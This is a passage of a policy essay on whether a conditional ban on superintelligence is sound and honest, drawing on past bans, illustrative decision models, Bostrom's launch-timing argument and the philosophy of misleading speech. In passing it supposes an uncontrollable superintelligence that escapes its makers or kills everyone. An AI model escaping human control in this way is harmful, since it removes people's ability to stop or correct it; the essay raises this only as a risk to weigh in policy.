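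The legislature had passed the law by 29 votes to 3 in the Senate and 91 to 6 in the Assembly. It voted for repeal in 2017 by 19 to 14 and 53 to 38, according to InfoSuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*. Scott Walker, who had voted for the original law as a member of the Assembly, signed the repeal as governor on 11 December. Under the new rules, instead of relying on an older mine's track record, the department must find that a new mine's proposed technology is *capable* of complying with environmental law.

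Norton (2017), in *Wisconsin and the Dangers of Sulfide-ore Copper Mining*, takes the repeal as a tacit admission that all such mines pollute. But a legislator might believe that clean mines exist and still think the proof too slow or too expensive. Even so, after 19 years without an accepted example of a clean mine, it was reasonable to suspect that none existed.

While Wisconsin's law was in force, companies went on mining sulphide ore elsewhere in North America, so an example of a clean mine could in principle have turned up. A global ban on superintelligence would lack this great advantage. An effective ban would leave no other jurisdiction to learn from, and if the ban failed, the resulting superintelligence might kill everyone who could have studied it.

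### The whaling ban after 1994

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments that sets limits on whale hunting, voted in 1982 to cut all commercial catches to zero from the 1986 season. The editorial *Whither Whaling?* recounts that the measure won the three-quarters majority the commission's rules required. Members had lost confidence in the old quota system, partly because they were unsure how many whales were left.

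Paragraph 10(e) of the commission's rules sets catches at zero and commits the commission to keep the decision under review on the best scientific advice and, by 1990, to assess its effects and consider other limits. The paragraph sets no condition for lifting the ban, so strictly it is an indefinite ban with a promise to reconsider. Many members nevertheless treated it as conditional on better science, and spent more than eight years getting that science.

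The result was the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take from a population even when estimates of its size are poor. The commission accepted it in 1994. But according to an International Whaling Commission press release that year, members still had to finish other work, including a system of inspectors and observers, before they would consider any catch limit above zero. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* suggested the ban might end in less than a year.

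The inspection scheme was a reasonable requirement. A formula for safe catches is useless if whalers lie about what they catch, and Soviet fleets had just been found to have secretly killed well over 100,000 more whales than they reported. The commission's page, *The 'moratorium'*, describes the requirement as a way to ensure that whalers keep to the agreed limits. But the scientists had done their part, and the ban now depended on a negotiation among governments, many of which did not want the negotiation to succeed.

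The wider scheme didn't succeed, and by June 1995 the British government was reporting little progress on it (Hansard, 1995). In 2006, after 14 years of discussion, the whaling countries narrowly won a vote on a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary" (Kenny, *Whaling moratorium threatened*). The count was 33 to 32, but they would have needed 49 of those 65 votes to change the catch limits, so the declaration had no legal effect. The ban was still in force after the commission's 2024 meeting in Lima.

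In *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (2013), Joji Morishita, a Japanese fisheries scientist who has represented his country at the commission, describes what he sees as the moratorium's contradictions and argues that whales are not endangered. That claim is too broad because some species are still rare, but the 1994 method was designed to permit hunting only where whales are plentiful. His opponents' stronger reply is that they object to killing whales at all. Evidence about the size of a minke population was never going to decide the matter for a government with that view.

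The Statement's wording would permit something similar. Governments could wait for scientific agreement and public support, and then ask for an inspection treaty as well. Some would ask for one because it would be sensible and others because they never wanted superintelligence under any conditions, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell which governments were which.

Whaling countries could also opt out of the ban. Norway had formally objected to it, which meant it was not bound, and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed within days. The ban continues for everyone else, and whalers kill far fewer whales than in the 1960s. The policy has therefore succeeded even though some countries still hunt, but a ban on superintelligence might achieve very little if one or two capable countries ignored it.

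### Safety and "broad societal consensus"

The restriction whose wording most resembles the Statement's concerns heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit on the subject in Washington. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, says clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers have resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues and there is "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

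The gene-editing summit's organisers avoided the words "ban" and "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*. They had no power to impose either, although many countries already prohibited germline editing by law. According to Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*, they judged that no proposed use met their criteria yet and recommended revisiting the matter regularly.

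Critics say the second condition can't be met. Some people believe that an embryo has the same moral status as a child. Others think it cruel to let a child inherit a fatal disease that doctors could have prevented. A safety trial wouldn't settle this disagreement. If "broad societal consensus" means near-unanimity across the world, the critics are probably right. But the condition requires consensus about a *proposed application*, and a narrow one, such as preventing a fatal childhood disease in families with no other way to have a healthy child of their own, might win broad support in a particular country. The Statement doesn't have this flexibility, because it requires agreement about superintelligence as a whole.

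In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born. Nobody had declared either condition met. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) cited the 2015 position and condemned He's actions, but it also listed criteria for acceptable future use, including independent oversight, a compelling medical need and long-term follow-up of the children. Broad societal consensus was not on the list, and the committee expected public acceptance to vary from country to country.

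The organisers had kept the safety condition and quietly dropped the social one. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations, including the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, asked for a ten-year international moratorium, replacing the condition with a time limit. The Future of Life Institute made the opposite change that October, moving from a time limit in its 2023 pause letter to conditions in the Statement.

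### A company's promise to itself

The nearest thing to a precedent within AI is a promise that the AI company Anthropic made in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy divided AI systems into levels of danger and specified safeguards for each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text described such a pause as temporary. It was to last until the safeguards had caught up.

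Anthropic's promise to pause would take effect only if capabilities outran safety, and would stop applying once safety caught up. Anthropic never announced a pause under it. On 24 February 2026, the company released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment (Anthropic, 2026). It blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard this as a broken commitment.

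Anthropic had a real problem, though one it could have foreseen in 2023. A company that stops alone bears the whole burden of stopping while its rivals carry on, and the danger to everyone else may hardly fall. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard. Anthropic could also rewrite the rule whenever it liked, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by early July.

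A law that applied to every company would remove the reason Anthropic gave, but a government could still have the same reason to drop its ban, because rival governments might not keep theirs.

### Who holds the key

The table gives each restriction's condition a plain verdict, and adds who had the power to end it.

| Restriction | Was the condition met? | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
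| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Arguably | The researchers who observed it | They lifted most of it after seven months |
| California's nuclear law, 1976 | No | The state legislature and governor | It still stands after 50 years |
| Nuclear laws in six other states | No | State legislatures and governors | They repealed them after 26 to 53 years |
| Wisconsin's mining law, 1998 | Regulators never found that it was | The state legislature and governor | They repealed it after almost 20 years |
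| Whaling moratorium, in force from 1986 | Arguably | Three-quarters of the governments voting | It still stands, but some countries whale anyway |
| Genome-editing position, 2015 | No | No single body | It survives without the social condition, after one known breach |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | The pause never began | Anthropic | The company dropped it after 29 months |

The two restrictions that ended soonest were the ones that the people under them could lift themselves. The whaling ban, which only a large majority of governments can lift, has outlasted the scientific doubts that helped bring it about. About 58% of the legislators voting in each house supported Wisconsin's repeal, so it would have failed under the whaling commission's rule. In these cases the voting rule seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the condition. California doesn't fit this pattern,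 since its legislators could have repealed their law by an ordinary vote at any time in 50 years and chose not to.

The table's seven rows are too few for statistics and are not a random sample. The cases are famous, mostly American, and chosen because their conditions were hard. Bans that end as planned can get little attention. For example, officials close fisheries until stocks recover and then reopen them, but few people write about it. A representative sample of all conditional bans would probably include many more that ended because their conditions were met. The six states in one row also shouldn't count as six independent cases, because most of them were waiting for the same federal repository.

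A ban can end even if nobody meets its condition. One clear repeal is enough to show this, and five states gave up waiting for a waste site. History cannot prove that a particular ban will last forever, because a law that has lasted 50 years may still be repealed the next year. The whaling moratorium and California's nuclear law look durable, but neither is known to be permanent in effect.

Disposing of nuclear waste is hard, and clean sulphide mining may be very hard, but nobody had proved that the condition in any of these cases was impossible to meet. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what legislators would do if most scientists became convinced that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Legislators might then hold to the ban more firmly than New Jersey held to its waste standard, because repeal would look suicidal, not just premature.

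Legislators who lifted a ban on superintelligence too early might also have no chance to restore it. By contrast, if a new mine poisons a river, Wisconsin can bring back its old law and sue the company. If the Asilomar scientists had been wrong about their weakened bacteria, they could probably have stopped the experiments again, though perhaps after some people had fallen ill. This difference is a reason to make a superintelligence ban harder to repeal than any of the state laws were.

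## When a conditional ban is a reasonable hedge

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence must decide how the ban can end before anyone knows whether superintelligence can be controlled. They can hedge by picking a policy that does tolerably well whether or not control is possible, even if it isn't the best policy in either case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through an example from Frank Jackson that philosophers often use. A doctor named Jill treats a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot find out which is which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100. A drug's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If B and C are equally likely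 to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0, while A has an expected value of 90. Jill should prescribe A, although she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

A conditional ban could be right for people who don't know whether superintelligence can be controlled, even though nobody who knew the answer would choose one. If they knew that control was impossible, they would choose an outright ban, because no mistaken consensus could end it. If they knew that control was possible, they would want to build superintelligence as soon as a method worked, without waiting for most of a divided field to agree.

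Drug A is an easy choice because relief is nearly as good as a cure and carries no risk of death. A conditional ban might have neither advantage, since scientists could fail to ever agree even when agreement is warranted, or could agree by mistake.

Economists have a related idea called quasi-option value, the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest whose owner could clear it for farming. She can clear it now, commit to preserving it for ever, or wait until she knows how valuable it is. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits can then choose the better option, so waiting is never worse than committing to preserve the forest for ever.

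By the same reasoning, a conditional ban could never be worse than an outright one if governments were certain to learn the truth, as the forest's owner is. But scientists could reach a false consensus, and governments could lift the ban because of it. The OECD chapter also warns that delay gains nothing if people cannot learn what they need to know. That might happen if only a finished superintelligence could show whether it was safe.

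### How long the ban would last

A small model makes these possibilities easier to compare. Nobody has measured any of the quantities in it, and all the numbers are illustrative. Let u be the probability that control is impossible. If control is possible, a true consensus forms at a rate of h per year. If control is impossible, a false one forms at a rate of f per year. Governments lift the ban as soon as there is a consensus of either kind, and never otherwise. The chance that the ban still stands after T years is then

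u·e^(−fT) + (1 − u)·e^(−hT)

Here e^(−hT) is the chance that no true consensus has formed after T years if control is possible, and e^(−fT) is the chance that no false consensus has formed if control is impossible. Both shrink exponentially with T, as does the chance of keeping control through many years of small risks.

This example assumes that if control is possible, the yearly chance of a true consensus is h = 0.03, which gives about a one-in-four chance in the first ten years. If control is impossible, it assumes the yearly chance of a false consensus is f = 0.001, which gives about a one-in-ten chance in a century.

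| Initial probability that control is impossible (u) | Chance that the ban still stands after 100 years | Probability that control is impossible, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 67% |
| 50% | 48% | 95% |
| 95% | 86% | 99.7% |

People who disagree about control should therefore expect the same ban to last for very different lengths of time. Someone who sees a 10% chance that control is impossible can sincerely call the ban temporary, while someone who puts that chance at 95% can reasonably expect it to outlive everyone now alive. But even if control were certainly impossible, at these rates there would still be an even chance of a false consensus ending the ban within about 700 years.

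The last column follows from Bayes' rule. A century without consensus has a 90% chance of occurring if control is impossible and a 5% chance if control is possible, so someone who began at even odds should be about 95% sure after such a century that control is impossible.

A late consensus also deserves less trust than an early one. If people start at even odds that control is possible, a consensus that forms almost at once has a 97% chance of being true. That chance falls to 88% after 50 years and 62% after 100. From about year 117, a new consensus is more likely to be false than true, because if control were possible, scientists would probably have agreed on a method much earlier. Legislators could allow for this by requiring a larger majority of experts the longer the ban lasts.

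### Whether the condition is worth having

To compare a conditional ban with an outright one, let p be the chance that a true consensus ever forms if control is possible, and q the chance that a false one ever forms if it is not. Let B be the benefit of a safe superintelligence and L the loss from an uncontrollable one, both compared with never building one. An outright ban that lasts for ever brings neither, so its value is zero. The conditional ban brings B with probability (1 − u)p and L with probability uq. It is the better choice when

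(1 − u)pB > uqL

or, rearranged, when L/B is less than (1 − u)p/(uq).

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, again only as illustrations, the break-even ratio at u = 0.5 is 18, so the conditional ban is better unless losing control would be more than 18 times as bad as a safe superintelligence would be good. The ratio rises to 162 at u = 0.1 and falls to about 0.95 at u = 0.95, where the outright ban is better even if the loss and the benefit are equally large.

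Someone who is nearly sure that control is impossible therefore has a practical reason, besides honesty, to prefer an outright ban, because the condition offers them a small chance of benefit and a larger expected loss. If there were no chance of a false scientific consensus (q = 0), the condition would add no risk, and even a one-in-a-million chance that control is possible would make it worth including. But q would have to be very close to zero. At u = 0.95, with a loss 18 times the benefit, the conditional ban is better only if q is below about 1 in 380.

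The values of p and q depend on how long the condition stays open. At the yearly rates above, the chance of a true consensus reaches 90% after about 77 years, and the chance of a false one reaches 5% after about 51. If the condition stays open forever, both chances approach 100%, and the break-even ratio at even odds falls from 18 towards 1. A hedge that works well for decades could therefore become a bad one over centuries. At these rates, legislators who began at even odds and thought the loss was five times the benefit should delete the condition after about 62 years, leaving an outright ban.

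People who refuse to estimate the probability that superintelligence can be controlled can still hedge by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best option would have. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this method to compare rules for dividing an AI company's computing power. It covers 13 possible versions of the technology without assuming how likely each is.

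The average regret is qL for someone who picks the conditional ban if control is impossible, and pB for someone who picks the outright ban if control is possible. With the same p and q, the conditional ban has the smaller worst regret when L/B is below 18. Comparing worst regrets avoids estimating u, but it leads to the same choice as setting u at 50%, which a person with strong evidence either way should not want.

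### Rates that vary

The duration formula requires a value for h, which nobody knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a similar uncertainty about how productive safety research is. In the main scenario, which rests on forecasters' judgments, safety researchers must halve the danger from the final model about 5.8 times to bring it under a ceiling. If they have all of a company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes about 17 months. If their research were a tenth as productive, they would need 14 years.

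A regulator in Gan's scenario can promise both a ceiling on risk and a delay of no more than a year only if research is at least 57% as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply. A ban can likewise limit the delay with a fixed end date or the danger with a safety condition, but limiting one leaves the other uncertain. A politician who promises safe superintelligence by a certain year is assuming that the research will go well.

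Uncertainty about h also reduces how much people can learn from waiting. Suppose h is equally likely to be 5.5% or 0.5% a year, which still averages 3%. After a century without consensus, someone who began at even odds would be only about 75% sure that control is impossible, compared with 95% under the constant rate, because control might just be very hard. The chance that the ban lasts the century also rises, from 48% to 61%.

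Scientists might also be working through a short list of approaches instead of facing the same chance of success every year. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives a simple example in which there is an 80% chance that a lost document is in one of a desk's eight drawers. The chance that it is in the desk falls to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven, while the chance that it is in the *next* drawer rises from 10% to 33%. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) points out how counterintuitive this is. Alignment researchers near the end of such a list could be right that their next attempt is more likely to succeed than any earlier one, while also having more reason than before to doubt that a solution exists.

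In the usual economic models of search, as in the one here, a project is either good or hopeless, and each failure makes it look worse. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) instead describes a search in which failures make the searcher more optimistic about the remaining projects, so she never willingly gives up. If safety research works like that, a hundred years of failure would not persuade a rational researcher that control is impossible, and the condition would always seem worth keeping. The 95% figure therefore depends on the assumption that a solvable problem gets solved at a steady rate.

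### Unsafe designs and early repeal

The choice formula also assumes that if control is possible, any consensus leads to a safe superintelligence. Scientists could instead endorse the wrong design, or a developer could depart from the right one. Let d be the chance of a disaster of this kind when control is possible. The conditional ban is then better when

(1 − u)(pB − dL) > uqL

With d = 0.05, the break-even ratio falls from 18 to 9 at u = 0.5. It falls much further for optimists, from 162 to about 16 at u = 0.1, because someone confident that a safe design exists still has to worry about whether people will build that design.

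Governments could reduce d by lifting the ban in stages. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, where people scale up a technology to see what happens, from learning by waiting. Doing is risky because in their model nobody can scale the technology back down, while waiting delays the benefits. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast a company can scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later if the evidence is bad. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which studies how fast to adopt a technology when society learns about its risks over time, also favours gradual adoption.

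A conditional ban is a crude version of such a cap, since it stays at one level until there is a consensus and may then disappear. A more careful law would raise the cap gradually after the consensus and keep the power to stop. This helps only if each small increase does limited harm. If the first system above the threshold could escape its makers, raising the cap slowly afterwards would not protect anyone.

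The formula treats an outright ban as one that never ends, although legislators can repeal it. Suppose they would repeal it safely with probability a if control is possible, and disastrously with probability b if it is not. Ignoring unsafe designs, the test becomes

(1 − u)(p − a)B > u(q − b)L

If a = 0.3 and b = 0, the break-even ratio at even odds falls from 18 to 12, because the outright ban already delivers some of the benefit. But b = 0 is improbable, since it means the legislature never repeals the ban by mistake. If b is also 0.05, the outright ban gives no more protection than the conditional one, and the conditional ban is better however large the loss.

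An outright ban is therefore safer only if legislators would be less likely to end it by mistake. They might be, because it has no conditions that someone could claim a dubious consensus had met. But pressure against a ban with no exit could also build until an impatient government repealed it. Legislators can repeal conditional bans too, as they did with some state nuclear laws, so p and q should also include the chance that they do this without waiting for scientists.

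### What a permanent ban gives up

The analysis so far depends on L/B, and people's estimates of it differ by factors of hundreds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to wide attention, has also argued that never building superintelligence would be a terrible loss.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left to live on average. He supposes that a safe superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend that to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

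(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

Bostrom's calculation is the choice formula with p = q = 1, B = 1,360 years and L = 40, so L/B is about 0.03. With the same ratio but p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the conditional ban is better than the outright one until u reaches 99.8%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a safe superintelligence would extend remaining life to 1,400 years. If it extended remaining life only to 60 years, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's calculation would drop from 97% to 33%.

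Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk declines. The best time to launch is after

(1/r)·ln[x(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if this is negative. At that point, another year of research would save no more expected life than people would lose by dying in the meantime. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years, and the remaining risk is 19%. No regulator of reactors would accept anything close to that, and scientists who thought the risk was 19% could hardly agree that superintelligence would be safe. Someone who accepted Bostrom's calculation would therefore find the Statement's condition far too strict.

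Slow research doesn't always justify a longer wait in this model. If the risk is 80% and never falls, waiting gains nothing, and launching at once gives the higher life expectancy. But if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch. Superintelligence that is uncontrollable in principle would carry that kind of risk, so even Bostrom's calculation supports an outright ban for someone sure enough of premise 1.

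In a more elaborate version, researchers test a finished system repeatedly and launch it when the results are good enough. Bostrom finds that this does better than any fixed delay, which supports using conditions rather than dates. However, he expects safety research to go fastest once people can study the real system. The Statement would forbid them to build it, so on his assumptions the ban would reduce h.

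Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object mostly to what its calculation leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong complained that the paper assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he does not believe only existing people matter, and that he was working out one part of a more complicated ethics.

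The critics are right that the 97% figure is no guide to policy. An average of life-years doesn't account for whether people consented to the gamble, and few would bet the rest of their lives at those odds. Bostrom himself notes that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But his argument shows that keeping a ban would lose lives, which the word "safe" tends to hide. Assuming the illustrative rate of 3% a year and his death rate, about 45% of the people alive when the ban began would die before a true consensus formed, even if control were possible.

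Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for someone who also counts future generations, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, because a few centuries are a tiny part of the time humanity might have. A permanent ban gives up far more than a long delay. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* classes both extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential, as existential catastrophes. In an interview described in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he said it was unlikely but possible that people would overreact to the danger and never build advanced AI, and that this would be a tragedy.

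The choice formula can express this disagreement. Let s be the value of a future without superintelligence as a share of the value of a future with a safe one, and suppose that an uncontrollable superintelligence destroys everything. Then L = s and B = 1 − s, so

L/B = s/(1 − s)

At even odds on control, the outright ban is better only if s is above about 95%, meaning that people could achieve nearly everything worthwhile without superintelligence. At u = 0.95, the threshold falls to about 49%. Bostrom's life-year figures imply an s of about 3%.

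A higher figure is easy to defend. Narrower AI, which the Statement allows, could still help cure diseases, and Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from such systems would justify a considerably longer wait. But a world that never builds superintelligence remains exposed to engineered pandemics and other dangers that safe superintelligence might prevent. This exposure lowers s. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise. Few people who are unsure whether superintelligence can be controlled could be confident that s is as high as 95%, so for most of them the conditional ban looks like the better choice.

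That judgement assumes that governments would lift the ban when scientists agreed. Bostrom thinks rules that allow development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify the standards precisely enough. He also fears that a pause could harden into a "de facto permaban". People might keep putting off the launch, like a swimmer who always intends to get into the cold water but not just yet. Or each generation of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would normally prevent such delays, but a well-enforced global ban would remove that competition. If this reluctance reduced p from 0.9 to 0.2, the break-even ratio at even odds would fall from 18 to 4, and the conditional ban would have little advantage over an outright ban.

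## Whether the conditional wording misleads

People have a good reason to ask for a conditional ban if they don't know whether anyone can control a superintelligence, but not if they are certain that nobody can, because the ban could then end only if someone wrongly judged that its condition had been met. If people who are certain sign the Statement anyway, a reader may wrongly conclude that they would accept superintelligence one day. Line 4 of the charge, that these signers are asking for "never" while saying "not yet", amounts to accusing them of misleading people.

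### Lying, misleading and concealing

Philosophers have not settled on one definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional one, under which a person lies if she makes a statement to someone else that she believes is false, intending that person to believe it. Orders and requests are not statements, so nobody can lie in this sense by giving an order or making a request. Although the document is titled a statement, its operative sentence is a request, in which the signers "call for" a prohibition. A signer who hopes that the ban will last forever does want that prohibition, so he has not lied by asking for it.

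People can also deceive each other without lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. The philosopher Jennifer Saul calls such an answer an attempt to mislead, and in her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* she argues that misleading is usually no better than lying. Suppose a cook uses peanut oil and tells a guest with a peanut allergy that he put no peanuts in the dish. If the guest falls ill, the literal truth of what the cook said is a poor excuse. Defenders of the Statement therefore gain little by showing that it contains no lie.

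Concealment can involve saying nothing. The extract *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads another person to a false conclusion, and adds that a deliberate deceiver must want someone to draw that conclusion. A shopkeeper who never mentions his religion isn't deceiving his customers. Silence is harder to excuse once a person has said something related to the matter. In an English case of 1886, a buyer's side asked a solicitor whether any covenants restricted the use of some land. He said he wasn't aware of any, which was true because he hadn't read the deeds. The court let the buyer out of the contract.

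### What "not before" suggests

The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. Blome-Tillmann's *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)* uses one of Grice's examples, in which a driver asks where she can get petrol and a passer-by tells her there is a garage around the corner. He hasn't said it is open, but she will assume so, because otherwise his answer would be useless. If he knows it is closed, he has misled her even though what he said is true.

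Listeners normally assume that a speaker mentions a condition because somebody might meet it. A person can therefore mislead AI companies by telling them not to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, while being certain that scientists could never truthfully agree.

Grice also thought that people in conversation expect each other to follow rules such as "Make your contribution as informative as is required." Someone who says that some athletes smoke usually suggests that not all of them do, because if they all did, "all" would have been more informative. "Never lift the ban" is likewise a stronger demand than "don't lift it before there is consensus", since any government that obeys the first also obeys the second. A reader could reason that the signers would have used the shorter, stronger wording if they wanted a permanent ban, so they must not want one.

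But a weaker claim can also suggest that the speaker doesn't know whether the stronger one is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Fred asks Gina whether all athletes smoke. If she answers that some do, she normally conveys that she doesn't know about the rest. "Not before" can similarly suggest that a signer hasn't decided whether the ban should ever end. A signer who has decided that it should never end would give a false impression under either reading.

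If scientists never agree, the literal wording of the Statement rules out ever lifting the ban. "Mozart died before he finished the Requiem" is true, although he never finished it. On an analysis that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in 1964, one event comes before another if it is earlier than every time at which the other happens. If the other never happens, there are no such times, so the first event automatically counts as coming before it. Lifting the ban would therefore count as lifting it before scientists agree, even if they never do.

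*Limitations of a modal analysis of before and after* (Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) examines a different analysis, which David Beaver and Cleo Condoravdi proposed in 2003. It takes "Mozart died before he finished the Requiem" to mean that he died earlier than the earliest date on which he finishes it in any "reasonably probable" course of events. He might well have finished it if he had lived, so the sentence makes sense. The analysis can also explain why "Mozart died before he flew to the moon" sounds odd, since he doesn't fly to the moon in any reasonably probable course of events, and so there is no date to compare. If the analysis is right, the word "before" itself implies that scientific consensus is a realistic prospect.

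Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld find serious problems with the analysis. For Mozart to survive the day he died, his illness must have gone differently some time earlier, and the analysis doesn't specify how much earlier. If history changes too early, he might finish the Requiem before the date he really died. They conclude that the older kind of account may be better. Some sentences with "before" also suggest no such prospect. Someone who says "I won't believe in ghosts before I see one" is not hinting that she expects to see one.

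Grice's own test can separate what the Statement says from what it only suggests. If a speaker merely implicates something, she can usually add that it isn't so without contradicting herself. "There's a garage around the corner, but it's closed" is fine, while "John is a bachelor, but he is married" is not. Now put the Statement's demand in plainer words and add a clause:

*Governments must not lift the ban before scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, which we expect never to happen.*

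The suggestion that consensus may come is an implicature, not something the signers literally said, because they could have added a clause denying it without contradicting themselves. That doesn't show that leaving the clause out is honest. Mary could also have added "and I went out with him last night" to her answer without contradicting herself, and she misled John by leaving it out.

The drafters would have committed themselves to more if they had written "not lifted until" instead of "not before". *Until's Janus head* (Zeijlstra and Iatridou, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of "until" in English. "She didn't leave until 5pm" commits the speaker to her having left at five, and the speaker can't take this back by adding that she never left, whereas "She was working until 5pm" leaves open what she did afterwards. A historian who wrote that nobody lifted the ban until 2060 would be telling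 readers that somebody lifted it then, but one who wrote that nobody lifted it before 2060 would not.

Readers still often take the wording to mean a ban "until" the conditions are met. Bloomberg Government opened its launch-day report by describing a ban "until that technology can be deployed safely", although it quoted the actual wording a paragraph later. In the blog post *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who help to fund alignment research describe the text they signed as a call for "a pause", which they hope will buy time for that research. The Center for AI Safety called the proposal a "Superintelligence Moratorium" in a headline in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By contrast, a reader of Mowshowitz saw the conditions as an excuse to suppress AI "more or less forever". These few reactions can't show how most people understood the sentence, but several careful readers,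 including some who signed it, understood it as a demand for a temporary ban.

### Four signers

Imagine four people who sign the Statement on the same day.

Anna is an engineer who thinks researchers will learn to control superintelligence within about thirty years. She wants the ban to last until they do. A reader who concludes that she would eventually allow superintelligence is right. If control turns out to be impossible, Anna will have been wrong about the technology, but she won't have misled anyone about her opinion.

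Boris doesn't know whether superintelligence can be controlled. He has chosen a conditional ban as a hedge, and its wording expresses his uncertainty well. A reader might think him more hopeful than he is, but he has done nothing to encourage that.

Clara believes that control is impossible, and she has written a book about it and repeats the argument whenever an interviewer asks. Anyone who knows her work will understand that she expects the condition never to be met, but her signature could mislead someone who sees only her name in a long list. If so, she would be misleading them unintentionally, since she has made her opinion as easy to find as she reasonably can.

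Clara may also be sincere about the condition. People who are nearly certain of something can still say what would change their minds. If she would reconsider once most of her scientific opponents and allies agreed on a safe method, "not before there is consensus" describes her position accurately, even though she expects never to have to reconsider.

David also believes that control is impossible, but he tells nobody outside the campaign. He thinks people will be more willing to sign if they believe the organisers would accept a safe superintelligence, and he wants them to believe this of him. If scientists did reach a consensus, he would call it a mistake and fight to keep the ban. That would not breach the Statement, because it never requires anyone to lift the ban. He is sincere in asking for what the Statement says, but he conceals that he wants the ban kept even if scientists reach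 a consensus.

Of the four, only David fits the charge, and his motive matters as much as his silence. A retired teacher who privately shares his opinion, signs the petition and never discusses it is not concealing anything, because she has no plan that depends on what strangers think of her. But if a neighbour asked whether she would ever allow superintelligence and she replied, "Not before scientists agree that it's safe", her answer would strongly suggest "yes, one day", which she would know was false.

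### What the signatories have said

Hardin's press release for the launch quotes people who resemble Anna and Clara. Bengio says that in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He is describing a research programme that ends in superintelligence. Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" and says that by definition people could "neither understand nor control" it.

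Fry's reason would make the consensus condition a contradiction in terms. But his reason doesn't follow from the Statement's definition, which covers how well a system performs and leaves open who controls it. Fry can hardly be hiding his belief that the condition is impossible, since he published it alongside the condition.

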